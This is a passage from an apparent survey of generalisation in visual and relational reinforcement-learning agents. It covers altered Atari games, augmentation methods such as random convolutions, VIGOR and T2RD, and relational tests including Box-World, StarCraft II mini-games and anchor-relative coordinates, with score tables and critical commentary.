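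The averages mix changes of colour with changes of rules, but the appendix lists scores for each variation separately. The table below gives all five variations that alter only colours, followed by a selection of the others. Each cell shows the raw score in the original game and then in the variation. A dash means no trained agent was available.

| Variation | DQN | C51 | PPO | IMPALA | i-DQN | MDQN |
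|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Appearance** | | | | | | |
| Boxing: player red | 92 → −2 | 77 → −7 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 96 → −2 | 95 → −2 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 41 → 2 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 259 → 8 | 284 → 15 |
| Breakout: all bricks red | 123 → 144 | 41 → 23 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 | 259 → 103 | 284 → 261 |
| Freeway: all cars black | 27 → 10 | 32 → 18 | 31 → 25 | 33 → 28 | 33 → 26 | 34 → 25 |
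| River Raid: new game colours | 14,030 → 439 | – | 16,186 → 368 | 17,421 → 721 | 11,251 → 379 | 15,340 → 234 |
| **Arrangement** | | | | | | |
| Space Invaders: shields moved 1 pixel | 4,173 → 1,314 | – | 1,406 → 1,533 | 11,514 → 10,415 | 3,225 → 3,853 | 6,183 → 2,863 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | – | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 3,225 → 1,037 | 6,183 → 820 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | – | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 3,667 → 328 | 3,961 → 1,412 |
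| **Rules** | | | | | | |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 32 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 33 → 0 | 34 → 0 |
| Kangaroo: dangers removed | 9,669 → 19 | 7,456 → 6 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 14,269 → 15 | 13,588 → 81 |

Colour changes alone can sharply lower a pixel agent's score. In Boxing, where the score is punches landed minus punches taken, all six agents went from near-total dominance to roughly a draw when the player's boxer was recoloured red. In the recoloured River Raid, none kept more than about 4 per cent of its raw score. Human players improved in the recoloured Boxing and in Breakout with a red paddle and ball.

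The damage depends on which object changes colour. PPO lost 99 per cent of its Breakout score when the paddle and ball turned red, but nothing when the bricks did. To do well in Breakout, a player must find the ball but need not tell one brick from another. Even so, i-DQN lost 60 per cent of its score when the bricks turned red. Random play scores zero in Freeway, so retained performance is a simple ratio of the new score to the original. When the cars were black, DQN kept 37 per cent of its score and IMPALA kept 85 per cent.

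Two variations of Amidar, one named after a paint-roller player and the other after pig enemies, appear to swap sprites, though they may change more. PPO's score fell from 1,052 to 271 with the paint roller but was slightly higher than usual with the pigs. i-DQN kept most of its score with the paint roller but fell from 666 to 70 with the pigs. Agents trained on the same game evidently come to depend on different parts of the picture, so one agent's result on one visual change is weak evidence about pixel agents in general.

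Greyscale conversion complicates the comparison with people, because a red boxer that stands out in colour may be nearly invisible in the network's input. Researchers testing colour changes should therefore check the preprocessed frames.

### Was the changed game learnable?

A low score in a variation is easier to interpret when compared with the score of an agent trained on that variation. Delfosse and colleagues ran this control with PPO agents trained for 10 million frames.

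| Variation | Trained and tested on original | Trained on original, tested on variation | Trained and tested on variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars all one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 |
| Freeway: cars aligned | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 |
| Boxing: one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Kangaroo: dangers removed | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong: barrels removed | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

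A PPO agent trained on Freeway with cars of one colour scores 32.7, so this version is no harder for PPO than the original. The drop to 24.6 is therefore a failure of generalisation.

The zeros in the last two rows don't measure generalisation, because PPO scored nothing in Kangaroo without dangers or Donkey Kong without barrels even when it trained on those versions. People found both much easier. In Kangaroo, though, agents mostly collect points by punching monkeys, and the variation removes the monkeys. That leaves a long climb with few rewards along the way, which is easy for a person who understands the aim but hard for an algorithm that learns from rewards. Making a game simpler for people doesn't always make it simpler for a learning algorithm, and this weakens the argument from simplifications wherever an edit removes a source of points.

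### One drop, two causes

Blüml and colleagues take the falling scores as evidence that agents rely on shortcuts. The colour changes may lower scores for a simpler reason, which is that new colours can give the network's later layers feature values that never occurred in training. The policy may have learned a sound rule, such as moving the paddle towards the ball, and still fail because its input no longer indicates where the ball is.

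Alternatively, the features may still be intact, but the policy's rule for choosing actions from them may fail. The cars in Freeway differ in both colour and speed, so a policy could judge a car's speed from its colour instead of from its movement over four frames. Painting all the cars black would remove that cue even if the network still detected every car. Both failures get the chicken hit more often, so we cannot tell them apart from the score alone.

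Lee and colleagues designed an image-classification test to expose a shortcut. They trained a standard network to tell dogs from cats using only bright dogs and dark cats, then tested it on dark dogs and bright cats. Accuracy fell from 95.0 to 40.3 per cent. A network with uninformative features would be right about half the time, so a score clearly below half means that this one was classifying by brightness. In most games, the score can't distinguish these two failures, because a policy with uninformative features and a policy that relies on a misleading cue can both score close to zero.

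Lee and colleagues also tested whether an agent's hidden features stay similar when the background changes, using recordings of people playing CoinRun against different backgrounds. They took a frame from one recording, found the frame in another with the most similar hidden features, and then searched the first recording for the closest match to that second frame. If the agent represents the same situation alike on both backgrounds, the final match should be within one frame of the starting frame. For the ordinary PPO agent, it was within one frame 18.9 per cent of the time.

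So the new background disrupted the agent's features before the agent chose an action. This suggests the agent failed because the input was unfamiliar, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut, because an agent that used the scenery as a landmark would also encode it in those features.

### Random convolutions

Lee and colleagues propose adding a convolutional layer between the screen and the agent. The training program redraws the layer's weights at random at every iteration instead of learning them, so the agent sees the same scene in different colours and textures. In 10 per cent of draws, the layer leaves the image unchanged.

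The layer's filters cover 3 × 3 pixels. Inside an area of uniform colour $c$, a vector of red, green and blue amounts, all nine pixels are the same and the output is

$$c' = \Big(\sum_{k=1}^{9} K_k\Big)\,c$$

where $K_k$ is the 3 × 3 matrix of colour weights for the $k$-th position in the filter. Two areas of the same colour therefore get the same new colour. Near edges the output mixes the colours on both sides, which alters the texture but leaves shapes roughly in place. An agent can't learn that the coin is yellow from such images, but it can learn the coin's shape and position.

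Training also penalises the agent for representing the two versions differently:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}}+\beta\,\lVert h(f(s))-h(s)\rVert^2$$

Here $s$ is the original image, $f(s)$ is the randomised one, $h$ is the agent's last hidden layer and $\beta$ is a weight set to 0.002. During testing, the agent averages its action probabilities over ten random versions of each frame.

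In the one-level CoinRun test, random convolutions with the penalty raised success on new backgrounds from 34.6 to 78.1 per cent. Random convolutions alone achieved 76.7, so the penalty adds little. Success was much lower with more familiar kinds of image augmentation (training on altered copies of the images): 43.1 per cent with random changes of brightness, contrast and saturation, 41.9 with random patches covered up, and 26.9 with colour removed. In the matching test, the share of frames that were matched back to their starting point rose from 18.9 to 67.8 per cent.

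Success rates were lower in a broader test, where agents trained on 500 levels using half of the game's visual themes and were tested on 1,000 levels using the other half. Agents trained with random filters succeeded on 58.7 per cent of levels, against 39.8 per cent for agents trained with patches of the image covered up. In a three-dimensional maze with new walls and floors, an ordinary agent scored 55.4 points and an agent trained with random filters scored 358.2. An ordinary agent trained on 16 hand-made variants of the maze, each decorated differently, scored 218.3.

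The method also scored 84.4 per cent on the dogs and cats with reversed brightness. So random recolouring can address both causes of failure when the shortcut is a colour. It widens the range of inputs the network handles and makes the colour useless as a cue. It can't prevent shortcuts that depend on position, such as following the opponent's paddle in Pong, because it doesn't move anything in the image.

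### VIGOR: keeping predictions steady

The agents described so far react to the current screen. Model-based agents also learn to predict how their internal description of the scene, called a latent vector, will change after each action. They choose actions by predicting several steps ahead. An unfamiliar background distorts the first latent vector, and the error carries into later predictions because each one starts from the result of the one before.

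Park, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, train the predictions to withstand this. Half of each training batch receives only a weak alteration, a shift of a few pixels. The other half also receives a strong one, which blends the frame with an unrelated image. The agent encodes both halves and predicts forward from them, and training pulls every prediction towards the encoding of the weakly altered frame that actually followed:

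$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dynamics}}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\lVert \hat z_{t+h}-z^{\text{weak}}_{t+h}\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat z_{t+h}$ is the prediction $h$ steps ahead, and the sum leaves out a factor that gives later steps less weight. A second loss pulls the encoding of a strongly altered frame towards that of a weakly altered version of the same frame.

The tests used six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which simulated bodies learn to walk, balance or reach, and four robot-arm tasks from Robosuite. Agents trained on clean images and were then tested on seven kinds of visual disturbance, including changes of background, lighting and camera position. The table gives mean returns over ten seeds. Park and colleagues added VIGOR to TD-MPC2, a model-based agent. SRM, the strongest of the eight competitors, hides random spatial frequencies of the image during training.

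| Benchmark | TD-MPC2 | SRM | VIGOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control Suite | 599.1 | 752.0 | 777.6 |
| Robosuite | 40.2 | 91.8 | 131.8 |

VIGOR beats SRM on Robosuite by 43.6 per cent on the mean but by only 16.2 per cent on the interquartile mean (58.7 against 50.5), where the confidence intervals overlap. Its advantage over the unmodified TD-MPC2 is much clearer. Adding VIGOR's components to DreamerV3, a model-based agent of a different design, raised returns from 635.3 to 767.8 on the Control Suite and from 64.3 to 98.1 on Robosuite.

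Park and colleagues tested VIGOR's components by removing them one at a time on two tasks from each benchmark. Without the prediction loss, the agent kept 89 per cent of VIGOR's performance on the Control Suite but only 46 per cent on Robosuite. Applying strong alterations to the whole batch cut performance on the Control Suite to 48 per cent, so more augmentation is not always better. Replacing the blended images with random convolutions or frequency masking still gave good results, which suggests the method does not depend on one well-chosen alteration.

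### Separating what matters from what doesn't

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, split the encoding of each frame into two vectors, content $\mu$ and style $\varepsilon$, and give the policy only the content. Their method, T2RD, makes an altered copy of each frame, either by blending in a photograph or by random convolution. Writing $\mu'_t$ for the content of the altered copy, training reduces three errors:

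$$\lVert \mu'_t-\mu_t\rVert^2,\qquad \lVert z_t-d(\mu'_t,\varepsilon_t)\rVert^2,\qquad \lVert \mu_{t+1}-P(\mu'_t,a_t)\rVert^2$$

Minimising the left-hand error makes the content the same for both versions of the frame. The middle error requires a decoder $d$ to rebuild the original encoding $z_t$ from the altered copy's content $\mu'_t$ and the original's style. Any trace of the altered colours in $\mu'_t$ would conflict with that style and spoil the reconstruction. The right-hand error requires a predictor $P$ to predict the next frame's content from the current content and the action $a_t$. It is included because some content, such as an agent's shadow, might be useless for control.

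The Color-Hard test is especially relevant because it recolours the agent's body as well as the floor and background. The other two tests replace the background with natural video. The table shows returns, out of a maximum of 1,000, averaged over five Control Suite tasks using the per-task scores reported by Wang and colleagues. None of the five methods computes relations between objects. DrQ trains on slightly shifted images, SVEA uses stronger alterations but keeps them out of its learning targets, PIE-G starts from an encoder trained on photographs, and SGQN learns a mask that picks out the important pixels.

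| Test | DrQ | SVEA | PIE-G | SGQN | T2RD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body and surroundings recoloured | 603 | 889 | 896 | 845 | 924 |
| Video background, easy | 578 | 848 | 835 | 897 | 900 |
| Video background, hard | 129 | 470 | 680 | 748 | 703 |

T2RD scored highest in 9 of the 15 combinations of task and test, sometimes by as little as one point. On the hard videos, it scored highest in three of the five tasks, but SGQN had the higher average. In two robot-arm tasks with altered backgrounds, T2RD scored highest in seven of the eight test settings.

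T2RD trains on no frames from the test environments, but its training alterations resemble the test changes. Random convolution recolours the whole scene, and blending in photographs puts natural images behind the agent. T2RD learns to treat whatever its designers chose to alter as "style", so its results show how well an agent can learn a specified invariance. They are weaker evidence of how it would handle changes that nobody anticipated.

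### What a relational agent has to beat

An agent with no relational module averages 924 out of 1,000 when its body and surroundings are recoloured. The encoder alone can handle a recolouring, so agents do not need relations to cope with changed appearance, at least in tasks like these.

PPO or DQN without augmentation is a weak baseline for judging whether relational agents cope better with changed appearance, because a random filter in front of the network can more than double its success. If a relational agent beats only this baseline, augmentation might have produced the same gain more simply. A fair comparison gives both agents the same augmentation and checks whether the relational one still does better. Robustness to colour is also not specific evidence for the value of relations, since Blüml and colleagues found that object-centric agents were largely insensitive to recolouring too.

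However, these repairs have been shown to work only on a narrow set of problems. The control tasks involve one body and at most a few objects, and neither VIGOR nor T2RD was tested on the recoloured Atari games. Changes of geometry also remain difficult. Park and colleagues report that rotating the camera still causes problems for VIGOR. Random recolouring does not prepare an agent for a new maze or for shields in a different place, where relational modules have a clearer theoretical advantage.

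Augmentation also requires someone to know in advance which features are irrelevant. Random convolutions would change the blue of Ms. Pac-Man's edible ghosts at every iteration, so the agent could not recognise them by that colour. It would need another cue, such as the ghosts all sharing the same colour, which is a relation between objects.

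## Tests of relational agents with familiar-looking objects

Most of the evidence cited for relational modules comes from tests in which familiar-looking objects appear in new numbers, places or combinations. The experiments differ in what they vary and in whether the agent has to find the objects itself or receives a description of them.

### Box-World

Zambaldi and colleagues designed the puzzle game Box-World to require reasoning about relations. Each level is a room of 12 × 12 pixels, and the agent is a dark grey pixel that can move up, down, left or right. A loose key is a single coloured pixel, which the agent picks up by walking over it. A box is two adjacent pixels. The right pixel is the lock, whose colour matches the key that opens it, and the left pixel is the contents, usually another key. One box contains a white gem, which the agent must collect.

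Only one sequence of boxes leads to the gem. Each key works once, and some boxes are distractors on dead-end branches. Suppose the agent holds a red key and two boxes have red locks. One contains a blue key, the other a green key, and the gem's lock is blue. The agent should open the box with the blue key, but it can only know this by looking one step ahead. Longer levels require it to look further. The agent earns 10 points for the gem and 1 point for each correct box, but if it opens a distractor box, it loses 1 point and the level ends. Keys and boxes are placed randomly, so their positions don't indicate the right order.

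The training levels had a path of one to four boxes and up to four distractor branches. The branches were one box long in one version of the task and three boxes long in another. Random moves solved 2.3 per cent of levels with a one-box path and almost none with a four-box path.

The control agent is the same as the relational agent, except that it has three to six residual convolutional blocks instead of self-attention. Each block applies two layers of 3 × 3 filters and adds its input back to its output. Both agents start from the same pixels and have to find the keys and locks themselves, so the relational agent doesn't have the advantage of a better object extractor.

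The relational agent solved more than 98 per cent of the training levels, and the control agent solved less than 75 per cent. One attention block was enough when distractor branches were short, but long branches required more blocks. Zambaldi and colleagues then tested both agents, without further training, on two types of new level.

| Test levels | Relational agent | Control agent |
|---|---|---|
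| Path of 6 boxes | over 88% | 5% |
| Path of 8 boxes | over 88% | 0% |
| Path of 10 boxes | over 88% | 0% |
| Withheld key-lock pairs | 97% | 13% |

The control agent already succeeded less often than the relational agent in training, but this explains little of the gap in the tests, because the control's success then collapsed while the relational agent's fell by about ten points at most.

The longer levels contain more boxes, but the boxes look the same as in training. These levels may demand less foresight than their length suggests, because an agent doesn't have to trace all ten boxes before it moves, and each box it opens shortens the remaining path. At each fork it only has to recognise the dead end, and if the distractor branches were no longer than in training, it doesn't have to look any further ahead than before. The result still shows that the agent's rule for choosing the next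 box works in a more crowded room.

In training, the withheld pairs of key and lock appeared only on distractor branches, never on the path to the gem, so both agents had already processed all the colours. The test therefore measures whether the agents can combine familiar colours in a new role. It does not show what they would do with a key in a colour they had never seen.

Withholding pairs this way also meant that, in training, opening a box with one of these combinations always lost the agent a point and ended the level. An agent could therefore learn to avoid such boxes on sight, and would then fail whenever it had to open one to reach the gem. The control's 13 per cent, far below its training score, fits this explanation, although Zambaldi and colleagues did not test it. If the explanation is right, the relational agent's 97 per cent is more impressive, since it could have learned the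 same shortcut from the same rewards.

### Stronger agents without relational modules

The control did not exceed 75 per cent on the training levels, perhaps partly because convolutional layers spread information slowly, whereas attention connects any two cells in one step. Each of the control's 3 × 3 layers carries information one cell further, and the shallowest version has six of them. A key and its lock can be 11 cells apart, so in that version information about the two may not meet until the last layers, at a cell midway between them, which leaves few convolutional layers for following the chain from one box to the next.

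Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, tested a convolutional agent that largely avoids this limitation. Their network, DRC, is a stack of convolutional layers with memory. It processes each frame several times with the same weights, so information travels further on each pass. It also feeds a pooled summary of the whole frame back to every position. It has no attention and no module for comparing pairs of objects.

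After 200 million steps of training on Box-World, DRC solved about 80 per cent of levels, the best residual network about 50 per cent, and the relational agent of Zambaldi and colleagues less than 10 per cent. The relational agent learned the task well with more training, and several other methods also reached near-perfect scores. Raposo and Santoro worked on both papers, so an unfamiliar or careless reimplementation probably doesn't explain the relational agent's slow start. These scores come from ordinary levels and don't contradict its lead on longer paths, but they show that an agent can master Box-World without a relational module.

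In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. According to *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), DRC agents trained on levels with four boxes and four targets can also solve levels with more, including some with five or six of each.

*Symbolic Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) describes a relational agent, built on a graph network, that trained only on 10 × 10 Sokoban levels with four boxes and generalised well to smaller and larger levels and to other numbers of boxes. DRC still outperformed it, solving 99 per cent of levels after the same number of training steps. The graph network also failed to train with more than ten rounds of message passing, which limits how far its computation of relations can extend.

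A relational module does not guarantee success on longer paths either. *A Study of Compositional Generalization in Neural Models* (2020) turned a simplified Box-World into an image-classification task, in which a network had to judge whether a path led to the gem. The networks were trained on paths of one or two boxes and tested on paths of three and five. Most did poorly even at length three. The best was WReN, which is built around a relation network. It beat a residual network pretrained on other images, but was still close to random guessing. The results may differ from those of the original experiment because training covered two path lengths instead of four, and because the networks had to judge a whole path at once, whereas an agent can work through it box by box.

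### StarCraft II

Zambaldi and colleagues also trained relational and control agents on seven mini-games from StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players command many units at once. The table gives the agents' mean scores over 30 episodes, with a human grandmaster's score for comparison.

| Mini-game | Relational | Control | Grandmaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move To Beacon | 27 | 27 | 28 |
| Collect Mineral Shards | 196 | 187 | 177 |
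| Find And Defeat Zerglings | 62 | 61 | 61 |
| Defeat Roaches | 303 | 295 | 215 |
| Defeat Zerglings And Banelings | 736 | 602 | 727 |
| Collect Minerals And Gas | 4,906 | 5,055 | 7,566 |
| Build Marines | 123 | 120 | 133 |

The paper's text describes the relational agent as equal to or better than the control in every mini-game, but the control scored higher in Collect Minerals And Gas. The relational agent led by 22 per cent in Defeat Zerglings And Banelings and by no more than 5 per cent in any other game. Both agents improved greatly on earlier systems, so most of that progress came from things they shared, such as a better learning algorithm and longer training.

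These scores come from the games the agents trained on. To test generalisation, Zambaldi and colleagues took agents that had learned to collect minerals with two marines and gave them a different number of marines, from one to ten. With five marines, the best run of the relational agent generalised better than the control. However, results varied widely between runs and the advantage shrank in larger networks, so they called for more work. In the abstract of the peer-reviewed version, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Relational Inductive Biases* (2019), Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues claim generalisation to more complex scenes only for the navigation task, Box-World.

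### More lava and larger rooms

Jiang and colleagues test generalisation in grid worlds. Their Grid-to-Graph rules, such as "left" and "adjacent", connect the squares of the grid, and a graph network then updates the feature vector $x_a$ of each square $a$:

$$x_a'=\sigma\Big(W_0x_a+\sum_r\frac{1}{|N_a^r|}\sum_{b\in N_a^r}W_r\,x_b\Big)$$

Here $N_a^r$ is the set of squares that have relation $r$ to square $a$, $W_r$ is a learned matrix for that relation, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The network uses the same matrix for "left" whether two squares are one or nine columns apart.

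In LavaCrossing, the agent must reach a goal square without stepping into the rivers of lava that cross the room. Jiang and colleagues trained agents on levels with two rivers and tested them on levels with one and three. They compared the graph network with a convolutional network and a Neural Logic Machine, an architecture for learning logical rules. The Neural Logic Machine received the graph network's relations as input data. The table shows average returns over five training runs.

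| Agent | Two rivers (training) | One river | Three rivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.958 | 0.960 | 0.790 |
| Neural Logic Machine | 0.955 | 0.960 | 0.918 |
| Graph network | 0.958 | 0.960 | 0.942 |

All three agents performed equally well on the training task, which makes the comparison easier to interpret than the one in Box-World. With a third river, the convolutional network's return fell by 17.5 per cent and the graph network's by 1.7 per cent.

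The test does not involve perception, because the agent receives each square as a list of zeros and ones that records its contents, and lava is the same symbol in every level. The networks also differ in how they combine squares, not only in their relations. The convolutional network joins the features of all squares into one long vector and gives each position its own weights, whereas the graph network pools them, keeping only the largest value of each feature. Jiang and colleagues compared these two methods in miniature Atari games and got mixed results, but they measured performance in training, so their experiment doesn't show how much pooling contributed to the result with three rivers. The Neural Logic Machine's small loss suggests that access to the relations matters more than the graph network's specific design.

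In a harder version of LavaCrossing, the river has no gaps and a pair of portals is the only way across. Jiang and colleagues added edges to the relational agents' graph to show where each portal led. The convolutional network could not receive this information. Average returns were 0.158 for the Neural Logic Machine, 0.096 for the graph network and 0.040 for the convolutional network. Even with the extra information, the relational agents lost more than 80 per cent of their return when movement followed a new rule.

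In Read to Fight Monsters, the agent must choose a weapon that works against a given monster, and the rules for which weapon beats which monster change every episode. The graph network received these rules as a table of facts. After training in 6 × 6 rooms, it won 86.3 per cent of games there and 96.6 per cent in 10 × 10 rooms. The larger rooms give the agent more space to avoid monsters, so the higher score does not mean its skill improved. Jiang and colleagues also trained agents on a reduced Box-World with a two-box path and one distractor. The graph network clearly beat the convolutional one, but they did not test either on longer paths.

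### More cubes than in training

Mambelli and colleagues vary only the number of objects in their robot experiments. A simulated robot with three fingers has to push or lift one of several identical cubes to a target position. The agent recognises the cube it must move by an identifier in its input, not by colour, and the other cubes are distractors. The agents trained with two distractors and were then tested with zero to nine. All the agents received exact object positions from the simulator.

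Agents with relation networks performed as well as they had in training with every number of cubes tested. This was true of both the standard version, which compares all pairs of objects, and the linear version, which compares each object only with the goal.

A third agent, which followed the design of Zambaldi and colleagues, also computed relations between objects, using self-attention. It failed completely when the test added more than two cubes, and it performed worse when the test removed cubes. Mambelli and colleagues tuned its settings extensively, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain these failures.

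This seems to contradict the Box-World result, where an attention-based agent coped well with extra boxes. Differences in training may explain this. The number of boxes varied between Box-World levels, which gave the agent some evidence that the number was unimportant, while the robot always trained with three cubes. When Mambelli and colleagues repeated the training with none, one, two or three distractors, the attention agent always did best at the number it had trained on. The standard relation network needed two distractors in training to generalise fully, and the linear version needed only one.

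Mambelli and colleagues also tested the linear version with an average in place of layer normalisation. This agent learned the task but did worse as the number of cubes grew. Reducing the module's output from 25 numbers to 10 cut success to about 60 per cent at nine objects, while increasing it to 100 led to a drop of about 20 per cent. So a relational module does not generalise to new numbers of objects just because it accepts them as input.

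Removing the relations had the largest effect, leaving the agent unable to learn the task at all. That result is harder to interpret, because Mambelli and colleagues replaced $g(o_i,o_{\text{goal}})$, which compares an object with the goal, with $g(o_i)$, which has no input for the goal. Unless the sum included the goal as a separate object, the agent could not know where to take the cube, and any agent would have failed.

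Attention might also generalise poorly because it lets irrelevant objects influence the result. Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, add a learned mask to the design of Zambaldi and colleagues, which switches the connection between each pair of cells on or off. In the first attention layer, each switch depends only on the two cells it connects, so a change elsewhere in the picture can't disturb it. Training adds a penalty:

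$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\alpha-\frac{n}{n_{\max}}\Big)^2\Big]$$

Of the $n_{\max}$ possible routes through the attention layers, $n$ are open. The target share of open routes, $\alpha$, is 0.05, so the agent learns to work with about a twentieth of the possible routes.

Horsch and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each game in Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels, and tested them on 100 unseen levels. The mask significantly improved scores on unseen levels compared with an ordinary convolutional agent and with an agent that masks pixels instead of relations. The gain was large in a dodgeball game, where the agent mostly needs to attend to a few things at a time. But new Procgen levels change the colours and backgrounds as well as the layout, so these scores can't show whether the mask helps with changes in appearance or in layout.

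### Coordinates relative to an anchor

The experiments so far build relations into the network or into a graph. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, put them into the coordinates. Object-centric agents usually receive each object's position on the screen. In Asterix, where the player collects cauldrons on several platforms, a cauldron just to the player's right then has different coordinates on every platform, and the agent has to learn the same response for each one. Derstroff and colleagues replace the screen coordinates with coordinates relative to one chosen object, the anchor. They call this format ORCA, for Object-Relative Coordinates fixed to Anchor:

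$$\tilde p_i=R\,(p_i-p_a),\qquad \tilde v_i=R\,(v_i-v_a)$$

Here $p_i$ and $v_i$ are the position and velocity of object $i$, $p_a$ and $v_a$ are those of the anchor, and the matrix $R$ rotates the scene so that the anchor always faces the same way. In Atari games the anchor is usually the player's character, which has no meaningful heading, so $R$ has no effect and the formula only subtracts the anchor's position and velocity. If the player is at (40, 60) and a cauldron is at (45, 60), the agent receives (5, 0) as the cauldron's position, and it receives the same values when the two are at (90, 20) and (95, 20).

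Derstroff and colleagues tested two networks, each with two input formats. One is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of fully connected layers that reads the objects in a fixed order. The other is a transformer, which relates the objects by self-attention and averages the results. The transformer with relative coordinates is called ORBiT. A fifth agent, which received pixels instead of an object list, served as a further baseline. All five agents learned with PPO for 40 million frames on each of 13 Atari games, with five runs per game. The table shows interquartile means of human-normalised scores.

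| Network | Screen coordinates | Relative coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Transformer | 0.54 | 1.10 |
| Pixel agent | 0.69 (from images) | – |

Within each row, only the coordinates differ, not the network or the object list, so the improvement must come from the coordinates. The comparison also separates relations from object recognition better than most. Both agents with screen coordinates received a perfect list of objects, yet both scored below the pixel agent. Self-attention over that list did not help either, and the transformer scored lower than the MLP until it received relative coordinates.

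Results varied widely between games. In Asterix, ORBiT scored 213,542, the transformer with screen coordinates 10,848 and the pixel agent 2,800. Relative coordinates barely helped the MLP there, raising its score from 1,226 to 1,265. ORBiT had a higher mean score than the transformer with screen coordinates in 11 of the 13 games, although the difference was tiny in three of them. It beat the pixel agent in only four games (Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and Tennis), tied with it in Freeway and scored lower in the other eight. ORBiT's average is therefore higher than the pixel agent's because of large margins in a few games.

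Derstroff and colleagues also trained agents to play table football in a simulator, with the ball as the anchor. ORBiT conceded 73 of 50,000 goals against the same transformer with screen coordinates, and 330 of 50,000 against an MLP agent. These results measure how well the agents learned the game, but not how well they cope with changes to it.

### Shifted scenes and modified games

Derstroff and colleagues tested robustness by changing the environment in three ways, with no further training. They shifted the whole scene within the frame, shuffled the order of the object list, and used HackAtari to make one modification to each game. They tested the shifts and the modifications on ten games each. The table shows the percentage of its performance that each agent lost, counting the lowest score the game allows as zero. A different zero point would change the percentages.

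| Agent | Scene shifted | Object list shuffled | Game modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, screen coordinates | 44% | 85–93% | 62% |
| MLP, relative coordinates | 5% | 85–93% | 7% |
| Transformer, screen coordinates | 50% | about 0 | 30% |
| Transformer, relative coordinates (ORBiT) | about 1% | about 0 | 4% |
| Pixel agent | 88% | – | 7% |

The near-zero loss under shifts follows from the definition of relative coordinates. The test adds the same offset to every object's position, and subtracting the anchor's position cancels that offset, so an agent with relative coordinates receives the same input as before. Derstroff and colleagues make this point too, and attribute the remaining losses to chance variation between episodes. The experiment confirms that the software works as intended, but its result was almost certain in advance.

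The object-centric agents read object positions from the game's memory, and the test shifts those numbers directly, whereas the pixel agent receives a shifted image. An object-centric agent that worked from images would need an extractor that still found every object after the shift, and Derstroff and colleagues assume a perfect extractor. The pixel agent's 88 per cent loss is a weakness, but that agent had not trained on shifted images. An agent trained on such images, as in DrQ, would be a fairer baseline.

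The comparison is less one-sided in the modified games, where the pixel agent lost 7 per cent and ORBiT lost 4 per cent. Relative coordinates therefore mainly fixed a weakness of screen coordinates that the pixel agent did not have. In Pong with a hidden opponent, for instance, the transformer with screen coordinates fell from 18 to −20, on a scale from −21 to 21, while ORBiT and the pixel agent kept their scores of about 14 and 17.

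In a different Ms. Pac-Man maze, ORBiT's score fell from 2,449 to 214 and the pixel agent's from 3,907 to 466. An interquartile mean can hide failures like these because it drops the lowest quarter of the results. Subtracting the player's position doesn't help in a new maze, because the routes between the player, the ghosts and the pellets have changed.

### The choice of anchor

Derstroff and colleagues built a small game called Tag to test how much depends on the anchor. The player chases a target around a square arena with five moving distractors and two fixed landmarks. Objects in Tag have headings, so the relative coordinates include the rotation $R$. The table shows how many times the agent caught the target in 500 steps.

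| Anchor | Transformer | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Player | 22.4 | 21.6 |
| Target | 20.7 | 10.3 |
| Landmark | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| Distractor | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| None (screen coordinates) | 1.8 | 5.6 |

Measuring positions from a landmark makes the input invariant to shifts just as well as measuring them from the player, because when the whole arena moves, the landmark moves with it and the subtraction cancels the shift. Yet the transformer with a landmark anchor caught the target 1.4 times, no better than with screen coordinates. Shift invariance alone therefore can't explain why coordinates relative to the player help.

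To see what the player anchor adds, suppose that, ignoring headings, the player is at (3, 4), the target at (6, 8) and the landmark at (2.5, 2.5). Relative to the player, the target is at (3, 4), which is the direction the agent should move in. Relative to the landmark, the player is at (0.5, 1.5) and the target at (3.5, 5.5), so the network has to learn to subtract the player's position from the target's to get that direction.

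If the player and target both move two units to the right while the landmark stays still, the target is still at (3, 4) relative to the player, so the agent can reuse what it has learned. Relative to the landmark, both positions have changed. Such repeated offsets between player and target occur throughout ordinary play, whereas the whole arena never moves during training. The player anchor helps because it directly provides the relation that the action depends on. A distractor anchor also makes the input invariant to shifts, but it describes everything relative to a randomly moving object that is irrelevant to the task.

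The results for Tag also qualify two earlier findings about networks. After training with five distractors, ORBiT caught the target about 22 times whether the test had none, one, five or ten. Self-attention can therefore generalise to new numbers of objects even after training on a single number, which it did not do in the robot experiments. And with the player as anchor, the MLP, which has no module that compares objects, caught the target almost as often as the transformer. In this game, most of the benefit came from a relation that the designers chose by hand and wrote into the input.

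## Tests of relational agents with new-looking objects and new games

The tests of longer paths, extra cubes and shifted scenes used objects that looked the same as in training. Fewer researchers have tested whether relations learned with one set of objects carry over to objects that look different, or to another game. Their systems differ greatly, and of those described here, only PrediNet learns for itself where the objects in an image are.

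### Altered versions of Breakout

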